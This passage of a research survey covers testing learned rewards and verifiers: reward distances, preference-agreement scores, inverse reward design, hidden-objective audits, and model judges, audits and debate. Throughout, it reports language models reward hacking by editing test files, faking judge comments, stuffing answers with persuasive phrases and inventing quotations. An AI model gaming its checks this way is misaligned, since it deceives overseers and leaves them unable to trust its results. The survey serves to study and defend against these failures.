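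The two copies differ only in their documents, so the gap between them is evidence of cause and effect, which a model's written reasoning can't provide by itself. The size of any single gap is less certain, since one party's documents may have been more convincing. That can't easily explain why the gap grew between snapshots given the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later snapshots absorb documents better, and found that this did not account for the growth. But the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the snapshots are not the model that OpenAI released. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to reach some other goal.

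The same test links reward-seeking to hacking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks, which they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals. On short Python tasks, believing that the grader preferred a style shifted the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average and the hacking version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so learning tricks for editing them would not have produced these shifts. The models seem to have learned to follow the grader more generally, gpt-oss-120b much more strongly than Kimi. This matches what Redwood's researchers had noticed while training them.

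## How can a person test whether a learned reward matches intent?

The usual test is to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can make a good reward look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, or hide a bad reward's faults if they don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A is later closed off, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

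Other tests examine the reward itself, some before any policy exists. They all compare the reward with a reference that a designer often lacks for a new task.

### Distance to a reference reward

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor comparison, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers and leaves the best policy alone. The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both differences first. It starts by replacing each reward $R$ with

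$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random. If someone has shaped $R$ with a potential $\Phi$, a higher $\Phi(s)$ lowers the first term and raises $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount. $\Phi(s')$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes the averages that remain. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves, which takes care of scale, and turns it into a distance:

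$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, opposite ones 1 and uncorrelated ones about 0.71.

In a small example world, the agent either has a key or doesn't, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first reward gives 1 for every pick-up. The second is the same reward shaped with a potential of −1 for having the key. The third gives 1 for every step that ends with the agent holding the key.

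| What the agent does | Reward for pick-ups | The same, shaped | Reward for having the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays without the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks it up | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Drops it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps it | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Under the first two rewards, the best policy is to pick up and drop the key over and over, while under the third it is to pick up the key and keep holding it. Most readers would instead pair the first column with the third and conclude that the second rewards dropping the key. Plain correlation also pairs them this way, at 0.58 for the first and third columns and −0.28 for the first and second. Converting the columns, with all four moves equally likely, gives the correct grouping. For a pick-up under the first reward, the result is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.275$. The whole first column becomes −0.275, 0.275, 0.225, −0.225, and so does the second,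 so their distance is 0. The third becomes −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, at a distance of 0.67 from the others.

A small distance also limits the harm. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert}{1-\gamma}\; D$$

where $\lVert R_A \rVert$ is the typical size of the reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which either policy makes some move more often than the comparison data did. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1$, a distance of 0.1 permits a loss of 160 times the typical reward, and an agent that collected the typical reward at every step forever would have a return of only 100 times that amount. The guarantee therefore means little unless the distance is close to zero.

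In practice, the distance predicted policy performance better than the bound guarantees. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where a point has to get around a wall. Two learned rewards were within 0.10 of the true reward, and policies trained on them did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Two others had distances between 0.40 and 0.93, and their policies did far worse. The same pattern held after the researchers moved the wall.

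They also built a reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On random moves, which rarely reach that spot, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than for either of the sound rewards, but policies trained on it failed. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the comparison mixed random moves with an expert's. A designer who doesn't know where such a spot is can't be sure that any given set of moves reaches it.

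### Better distances, and the missing reference

EPIC's conversion averages over random pairs of states, including moves that cannot happen, such as a robot arm jumping across the table. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward's values for such moves are unreliable because its training data doesn't include them. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that uses the environment's dynamics to determine which moves to average over.

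Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the bound scales with the size of the rewards, which can be large even where all policies earn nearly the same return. They define a family of distances that give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy. A small distance guarantees a small loss, while a large one means that some change of policy looks like an improvement under one reward but greatly lowers return under the other. They also prove that any two distances with both kinds of bound agree up to constant factors. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for one of the new distances.

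Outside small environments, researchers have to estimate these distances from samples, and the estimates are hard to interpret. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The real distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is correct, but a designer with one candidate reward and an estimate of 1.1 would not know whether to use it.

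The larger difficulty is that all these distances need a reference reward already known to be right, and a designer who had one would rarely need to learn another. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends these distances for datasets that come with true rewards. Gleave and colleagues concede that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models learned by different methods or from different data, since a large group is more likely to be correct. This helps against errors peculiar to one method, but if people consistently approve of a hand that only seems to grasp the object, every model in the group will reward hovering.

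A distance also doesn't measure how well an agent learns from a reward. A sparse reward and its shaped version are at distance 0, although an agent may learn quickly from one and hardly at all from the other. And if the reference reward is faulty, as the benchmark reward for walking was, a small distance from it doesn't show that the learned reward matches intent.

### Screening with known successes and failures

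A designer without a reference reward may still have recordings of attempts and know which ones succeeded. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use such recordings in CARD, one of the methods in the BIRD comparison. CARD trains a policy on the language model's first reward and keeps recordings of the attempts. It then scores these recordings with each revised reward before training on it. A reward passes if enough of the successful attempts score higher than failed ones. Otherwise, CARD skips the training and sends the language model a report on the attempts that the reward ranked in the wrong order.

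The score is the discounted return divided by the number of steps. Sun and colleagues divide by length because many episodes end as soon as the robot succeeds, so a long failure can collect more reward than a quick success. That is a fault in the reward, and dividing by length hides it. Suppose a successful attempt takes 50 steps and earns 0.6 per step, while a failed one hovers near the goal for 200 steps and earns 0.4 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are 23.7 for success and 34.6 for failure. Divided by length, they are 0.47 and 0.17, so the reward passes the test. But the agent is trained to maximise the return, so it will learn to hover.

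CARD compares the reward with success labels, which are a measured objective, so it can't find a fault that the labels miss. It could even reject a correction to the reward. If the care robot's recordings include a violent scratch labeled a success and a gentle attempt that just missed, a reward that properly penalizes force may rank the miss higher, and CARD's screen would count that pair against the reward.

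### Agreement with a person's ranking

A person who watches both recordings can prefer the gentle miss. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward agrees with such preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of attempts that a person has compared and checks which of the two has the higher return under the reward:

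$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1, and shaping doesn't affect it if both attempts in a pair start from the same situation and the final potential counts as zero.

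In their self-driving car example, the reward gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would rather the car stayed parked. The three outcomes and this driver form six pairs, and the reward orders five correctly, so $\sigma = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

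The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, which is a weakness here because the one disagreement is about whether the car should risk people's lives. A designer can tell from the 0.67 that something is wrong, but has to look at the pair to see that the penalty for a crash needs to be raised above 90.

In a small version of the hungry-thirsty world, coefficients from ranking 12 attempts correlated strongly with those from ranking 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking attempts that differ visibly, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. Twelve attempts may be too few in a larger world, and no number is enough if none of them shows the behaviour that training will eventually produce.

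The same caution applies to a recent use of the coefficient. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had Gemini 3 write rewards for three simulated tasks and compared each with a reference reward on 500 attempts. In one task, which was giving insulin to a diabetes patient, the reference first prioritized health risks. The written rewards then scored 0.16 with no description of the goal, 0.27 with a realistic description and 0.21 with a very detailed description written by a model that had seen the reference's code. When the reference instead stressed the cost of treatment and the risk of death, the two descriptions led to scores of 0.79 and 0.84. The designer could tell these cases apart only by comparing the written rewards with the reference. The 500 attempts also came from agents in training on the reference reward.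 They would include few of the exploits that an agent trained on a faulty reward might find, so even a high score would leave those untested.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting preferences before anything runs, using a method called EARS. Language models first agree on a few measurable quantities, which for a pandemic could be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then generates pairs of outcomes, has a respondent choose the better one in each pair, and fits weights to the answers. In the insulin task with health risks given priority, a language model answered from the same two descriptions, and the resulting rewards scored 0.85 and 0.84. In one of the traffic settings, the method did worse than asking for a reward directly. No person has answered the questions yet, and some of the generated outcomes may be physically impossible,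 so it is unclear how well people would cope with them.

The ranking can also train the reward. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, replace the count of agreements with a smooth version,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two attempts, $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and a large $\alpha$ brings the result close to the plain coefficient. Their loss is 1 minus this value. A single mislabelled pair can add at most 2 to it, whereas the usual Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, rewards trained this way produced more distinct driving styles than the usual loss did. But a reward trained to agree with a set of rankings will agree with them whether or not it is sound, so a test then needs new ones.

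### Looking inside the reward model

Rankings test a reward only on the attempts that someone has collected. If people could see what a reward model responds to, they might spot a fault before it appeared in any attempt. Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output.

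In Michaud and colleagues' grid world, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covers. The reward model was trained on correct rewards and receives the picture before and after each move. The goal's position is visible in the first picture, but a saliency map showed that the model mostly used the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut of giving 1 whenever no goal block is visible, and they tested this by editing pictures by hand. When they removed the goal, the model gave about 1. When there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them, it gave about 0, and when there were many goals, it gave a negative number.

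In a world with two goals, agents trained on the faulty reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one, even though the fault looks serious. The fault shifted the values without changing which actions were best. It would be disastrous in a world where some object made all goal blocks disappear, because the agent would head for that object.

The Atari game *Seaquest* gave a similar result. The reward model responded mainly to the score on the screen. With the score hidden, its output became noisy, yet an agent trained on that output still averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Saliency maps therefore mislead by treating every change in output as important, even though multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the two best outcomes changes it. Michaud and colleagues used the maps to decide what to edit in the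 pictures and drew their firm conclusions from the edited pictures.

A person can probe reward models for language more exhaustively. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Brian Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to value-laden questions. Models trained for similar purposes disagreed substantially. Scores shifted with the wording of the question, common words scored higher than they should, and some models showed biases towards particular groups of people. This method needs no reference reward, because a person can read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and object to them. However, policies usually write much longer answers, and the method would not reveal a preference for length or for confident citations of nonexistent articles.

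### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward can also be incomplete because its designer never thought of some situation, and no inspection of the reward will reveal that gap. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as only evidence of what the designer wants, with a meaning that depends on where the designer expected to use it.

Let $\phi$ be a list of what happens on a route, such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt. The written reward gives these items the weights $\tilde w$, and the true objective gives them the unknown weights $w^*$. In the designer's training world, a robot that follows $\tilde w$ produces certain average counts, $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$. By the true objective, this behaviour is worth $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour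 in that world:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)}, \qquad Z(w^*) = \int \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(w')\big)\,dw'$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. $Z$ adds up the same expression over all the rewards $w'$ that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w^*)\,\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)}$$

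Without $Z$, an objective that gives every route a high value would seem to explain any written reward.

In the paper's main example, a designer trains a robot on maps with dirt, grass and a target. The robot is then deployed where there is also lava. Because no training map contains lava, the count for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The true weight of lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $Z$, so it has no effect on either. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava were independent of the other weights, they do not change, even if the written reward lists lava with a weight of 0.

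Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. A short route crosses two squares of lava and is otherwise worth 8, while a detour is worth 6.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −12 | 8 | 28 | 8 | −12 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that is uncertain about its objective will still drive into the lava if it maximises the average reward across the possible objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible objectives and choose the route whose worst-case reward across them is highest, which is the detour.

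The same caution helps when two signals always agreed in training. In a second version, two sensors identify the terrain, and lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot cannot tell from the training maps which sensor the designer meant it to rely on, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify. In the experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The task was much harder when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

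The drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. If the new squares held gold worth 10 each, it would still take the detour and give up 22 points. Worst-case planning also depends on where zero lies on the scale of each possible objective, so the designer has to choose a reference point, such as the robot's average behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions. These questions are probably its most useful product for a person checking a reward, since people can easily answer "what is lava worth?" once asked.

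Inverse reward design does not need a reference reward, but it does need an accurate description of the training world and a designer whose reward works there. If the care robot already pressed too hard in the simulator, the pressing would count as evidence that the designer approves of it. Assuming a competent designer is also optimistic, since the experts Booth and colleagues studied often got their rewards wrong.

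### Searching a trained model for its objective

People can study a trained model to find out what it learned to pursue. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever its training indicated reward models would score highly.

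Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training method then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret.

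The result is encouraging about people's ability to detect a hidden objective, but the conditions were favourable. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the biases in plain language. When a model picks up an objective by accident from a faulty reward, there are no such documents to find. The fourth team's failure is also weak evidence about how much access matters, because there were only four teams and one model. Still, most people outside an AI company have only the access that the fourth team had.

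### How well people judge rewards

Most of these tests rely on a person to write the reward, rank the attempts or notice that an explanation looks wrong. Booth and colleagues found that experts had trouble writing rewards. The experts graded each state separately, and they also overfitted the reward by adjusting it until one algorithm did well with it. Watching more training runs with the same algorithm does not correct this, because each run shows only that the reward suits it.

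People often pick the worse of two finished rewards, even though choosing a reward is easier than writing one. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners saw 12 ranked attempts from the hungry-thirsty world and picked which of two rewards fitted the ranking better. Some of the rewards contained the mistake of grading states separately. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient for each reward, they were right 93% of the time. Six participants took longer without the coefficient and still chose worse.

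The participants believed that the ranking came from an expert, but the researchers had produced it from the task score. A program could therefore have done the participants' job by picking the reward with the higher coefficient. The study shows that people find it hard to add up rewards in their heads, which computers do well. It doesn't test whether an expert's ranking would have captured what the expert wanted.

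The 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues came closer to that, because one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. Another 11 practitioners then set eight weights in the reward for *Lunar Lander*, using 15 of those pairs as a guide. Everyone could see the return of both clips in each pair, and six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is only just statistically significant, and with so few people, one or two unusual participants could account for much of it. Still, it is striking that seeing the coefficient helped so much, since the others could have worked it out by counting pairs. Even with this help, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

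These studies suggest that people do better when they compare whole attempts and leave the arithmetic to a program. But they need to be shown what matters in each attempt. People ranking videos of the care robot could have approved a reward that hurts the patient, because video doesn't show force.

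## Can the checking be handed to another model?

People cannot read every reward function a search produces or every answer a language model gives in training, but a model can. However, a model that checks a reward is itself a learned judge, so training can exploit its errors too. A second model could check the first, but then the second needs checking, and this regress ends only at something that does not depend on a model's judgment, such as a known answer, a measurement or a person's decision. Several experiments from 2026 give an idea of how much a model's check needs to rely on these.

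### A model that marks its own answers

In the simplest arrangement, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a model solves a maths problem, and an evaluator then reads the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the same small model as the solver, Qwen3-4B-Base, and training used no correct answers.

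At first, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

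Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Unlike the reward models that McKinney and colleagues averaged, these four evaluators seem to have shared a weakness, a tendency to agree with confident claims.

Showing the evaluator the correct answer to some of the problems prevented the collapse. With 10% of the answers, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. It isn't clear why 1% is enough, since persuasive phrases can still earn reward on the other 99% of problems.

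The wording of the question put to the evaluator also matters. In another experiment, the model received the true answer with each problem during training, but a random answer in the test. Models trained to get the right answer had learned to justify whatever answer they were given, even when the reward came from the true answers. Rentschler and Roberts then asked the evaluator whether the whole solution led logically from the question to its answer, right or wrong. The model trained on that question solved over 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers. The evaluator detected a fault that checking against an answer key would miss, but only after a person thought to ask about it.

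### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that some outside information is necessary. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B. In one possible world both are correct, and in another B is wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training takes the same steps and leaves the same records. No program that reads only these records can tell the two worlds apart, even if it has every weight and gradient. It also can't safely correct the training, because making B less likely helps if B is wrong but does harm if B is correct.

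The proof does not cover a monitor that knows something about the task, such as a model that can solve the problem itself. The monitor's knowledge is then the outside information, and the check is only as good as that knowledge.

The experiment used a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used the results of auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness, 95.2% of the final model's answers were correct. Auditing all accepted answers raised this to 97.2%.

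The correction relies on a simple sum. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the probability of acceptance is

$$p = p_G + p_H$$

where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ that of an accepted wrong one. The method finds the change in the policy that would make the wrong answers found by the audits less likely, and removes the part of it that would affect $p$. Any probability that the correction takes from $p_H$ must then go to $p_G$. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, the sum no longer holds and neither does the guarantee.

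A verifier that is harmless for one policy can harm another. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

### Where to spend a few strong checks

Developers often have a strong check that costs too much to run on every answer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of strong checks. In one of its two environments, a model writes programs for LeetCode, a collection of coding problems. The weak check runs a test function that the answer may supply, so an answer can fool it. The strong check runs the problem's real tests. About a quarter of the model's answers were already hacks when the experiment began, and the budget allowed the strong check on a third of the answers that passed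 the weak one.

The first decision is what reward to give a hack that the strong check catches. The weak check gives $a = 3.5$ for a pass and $b = 0.5$ for a failure, so $b$ seems the natural choice. But GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Take a group of 16 answers with four hacks and twelve failures:

| Reward for each hack | Group average | Hacks, relative to average | Failures, relative to average |
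|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 3.5$ (not caught) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $2b - a = -2.5$ | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Giving the caught hacks a reward of $b$ makes all 16 rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. Uncaught hacks in other groups still push the policy towards hacking. The reward $2b - a$ is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it, so every number in the last two columns changes sign, and the group pushes the policy away from hacking as strongly as it would have pushed towards it. The reversal is exact only if every passing answer in the group is a hack and all the others earn $b$.

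The second decision is which answers to check. The version of GRPO used here also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. When $k$ of $K$ answers pass and the rest fail, each passing answer gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16 answers, a single passing answer gets a push of 3.75, but if twelve pass, each gets 0.56. Groups with few passes also take little work to check. Li and colleagues therefore checked whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes.

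In all three runs, the targeted method reduced hacking to almost nothing within about ten steps. With the same penalty and budget rule, hacks still made up 36% to 52% of answers late in training when groups were chosen at random, and 46% to 56% when single answers were chosen at random. Without any strong checks, the figure was 53%. The targeted method also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because fewer answers passed as hacking disappeared.

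Both decisions were necessary. In a variant that checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step, rewarding caught hacks with $b$ left late hacking at 46%, compared with 0.04% for $2b - a$. Even checking every passing answer was unreliable with $b$, leaving late hacking between 1% and 21% in three runs. The method still worked when its budget covered a fifth of the passing answers, but when it covered a tenth, late hacking was at least 40% in both runs.

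On the arithmetic puzzles in the second environment, the method came within about two points of a full audit's accuracy on new problems while using 28% of the checks. The runs were short (40 steps) and used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues treat the strong check as reliable, which is reasonable for a real test suite. They note that a strong check with blind spots would push the policy towards them, so using a model as the strong check would bring back the original problem.

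### Checking the verifier before training

A developer would like to know whether a verifier is safe before training on it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this exactly, using access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features decide each case. A language model had to explain the decisions, and the exact reward measured whether it cited the features that mattered and no others.

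They then trained the model with seven types of flawed verifier. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize explanations that also cited irrelevant features. After training, explanations averaged 0.940 on this verifier, but their exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. When the model was trained with the exact reward instead, the exact score rose to an average of 0.871.

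Two measurements helped to predict the result: how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it scores explanations too generously on average. Both were made on prepared explanations, without training any model. For the same rate of wrong preferences, generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that a generous verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a strict one mostly fails to reward good behaviour.

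One of the seven verifiers was a language model that identified the cited features. It preferred the worse explanation in 9% of pairs and was slightly strict. The model trained with it reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. This is encouraging for handing the checking to another model, but it was a single run, and the researchers could tell that the verifier was good only because they had the exact reward to compare it with.

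The findings held up only in part. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features did harm in all ten further runs with other settings, and the harm was clear in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### Why an audit gets worse as the policy gets better

A verifier that passes such a test may still need checking during training. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a natural way to do this goes wrong when a task has several requirements. Suppose a care robot succeeds only if it reaches the itch and presses gently, and one verifier scores only gentleness. The audit measures how often, among the robot's latest attempts, the verifier scores a successful attempt above a failed one, with ties counting half. This measure, called AUC, is 1 for perfect ordering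 and 0.5 for guessing.

Early in training, most failures are rough, and the verifier scores them below the successes. Later the robot presses gently nearly every time, so most failures are gentle attempts that miss the spot, and even a perfect gentleness verifier can't distinguish these from successes. If $q$ is the share of failures that are gentle, its AUC is

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

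In an experiment with maths answers, where the verifier checked only the format, the corresponding share rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The learned verifier fell from 0.92 to 0.51, whereas a perfect one would have fallen to 0.52. The policy's success rate more than doubled over the same period, yet the learned verifier still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

A developer who mistakes this for a fault may retrain the verifier on the latest attempts and create a real fault. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with programs that process heart signals, where the verifier predicts whether a program fits a device's limits on memory and speed. When they retrained it on whether each recent program succeeded overall, its AUC for the device limits, measured on programs from before the policy improved, fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. Retraining on labels for the device limits prevented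 most of the drop, but in one of four settings the AUC still fell to 0.77 because too few of the recent programs broke the limits. Adding older programs, including failures, kept it at 1.00 in every setting.

A verifier retrained only on fresh attempts by the current policy can lose the ability to detect mistakes that this policy no longer makes but another policy may make.

### Predicting when a reward is too high

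Researchers can also train an auditor to recognise a reward model's errors. In *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a video model generates a video of what a robot's planned movements would lead to, and a reward model scores it. A grasp may look firm in the video but slip when the robot carries it out. The researchers collected 32,000 generated videos, each paired with the matching execution in a simulator, and trained an auditor to predict when the reward model's score would be much too high.

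The system replaces an existing training example with a new one only if the new one scores clearly higher and the auditor rates the score as trustworthy. Robots trained on the existing examples succeeded in 73.3% of simulated attempts. Replacing examples by score alone, with the same required margin, raised the success rate to 74.8%, and adding the auditor raised it to 76.3%. In recordings of a real robot, 35 of the 60 attempts selected by score alone finished the task cleanly, for instance without collisions, compared with 42 of 60 when the auditor was also used.

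The auditor is only modestly effective as a filter. In an offline test, it let through 111 replacements, 59 of which were worse than the examples they replaced. Its information about the reward model's errors comes from the recorded executions, so a different robot policy may require new recordings. The researchers also had to define a good execution, using a formula with their own weights for progress, safety and other qualities.

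### Training judge and policy against each other

To keep the judge ahead of the policy, people have to keep finding and labelling new hacks. Supporters of adversarial training want to automate this as well. The judge trains on the policy's latest hacks while the policy trains against the judge. If both have similar abilities and computing power, they should keep pace.

Some results suggest that the checking can be handed to another model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), reward models trained to resist attacks produced policies that drifted less from their starting point and gave answers that a model judge preferred. A more capable judge may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies severely hacked the judges they were trained with when those judges did not reason before giving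 a verdict. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well both with those judges and with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Their scores with gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which the paper interprets as the policies discovering effective strategies for earning reward. Those strategies may be better answers or a trick that works on both judges, and approval from another model cannot show which.

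The strongest evidence comes from maths, because the researchers could compare the results with the true answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trains one model in two roles. The solver answers a problem, and the critic argues that the answer is wrong. A weaker judge, which does not change during training, reads both and votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share $r$ of votes it receives, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

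Without a critic, the solver soon learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

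The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solver's answer. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words worked here, though they prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned slowly. They have not tested the method on tasks without a checkable answer, where a persuasive falsehood may be harder to expose.

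The judge may also be unable to keep up with the policy indefinitely, even with equal computing power. The policy can submit as many answers as the developer will pay for, and every score gives it more information about the judge. The judge learns what people want from examples they have labelled, and it cannot produce more of those itself. If the policy finds a borderline case that nobody has labelled, further training on the existing examples does not establish how the judge should score it.

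Wang and colleagues report in their survey that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge without outside human preferences. They also warn that the judge and the policy may settle together on a better-hidden form of reward hacking. Ding and colleagues' results without the doctors' rubrics fit this concern.

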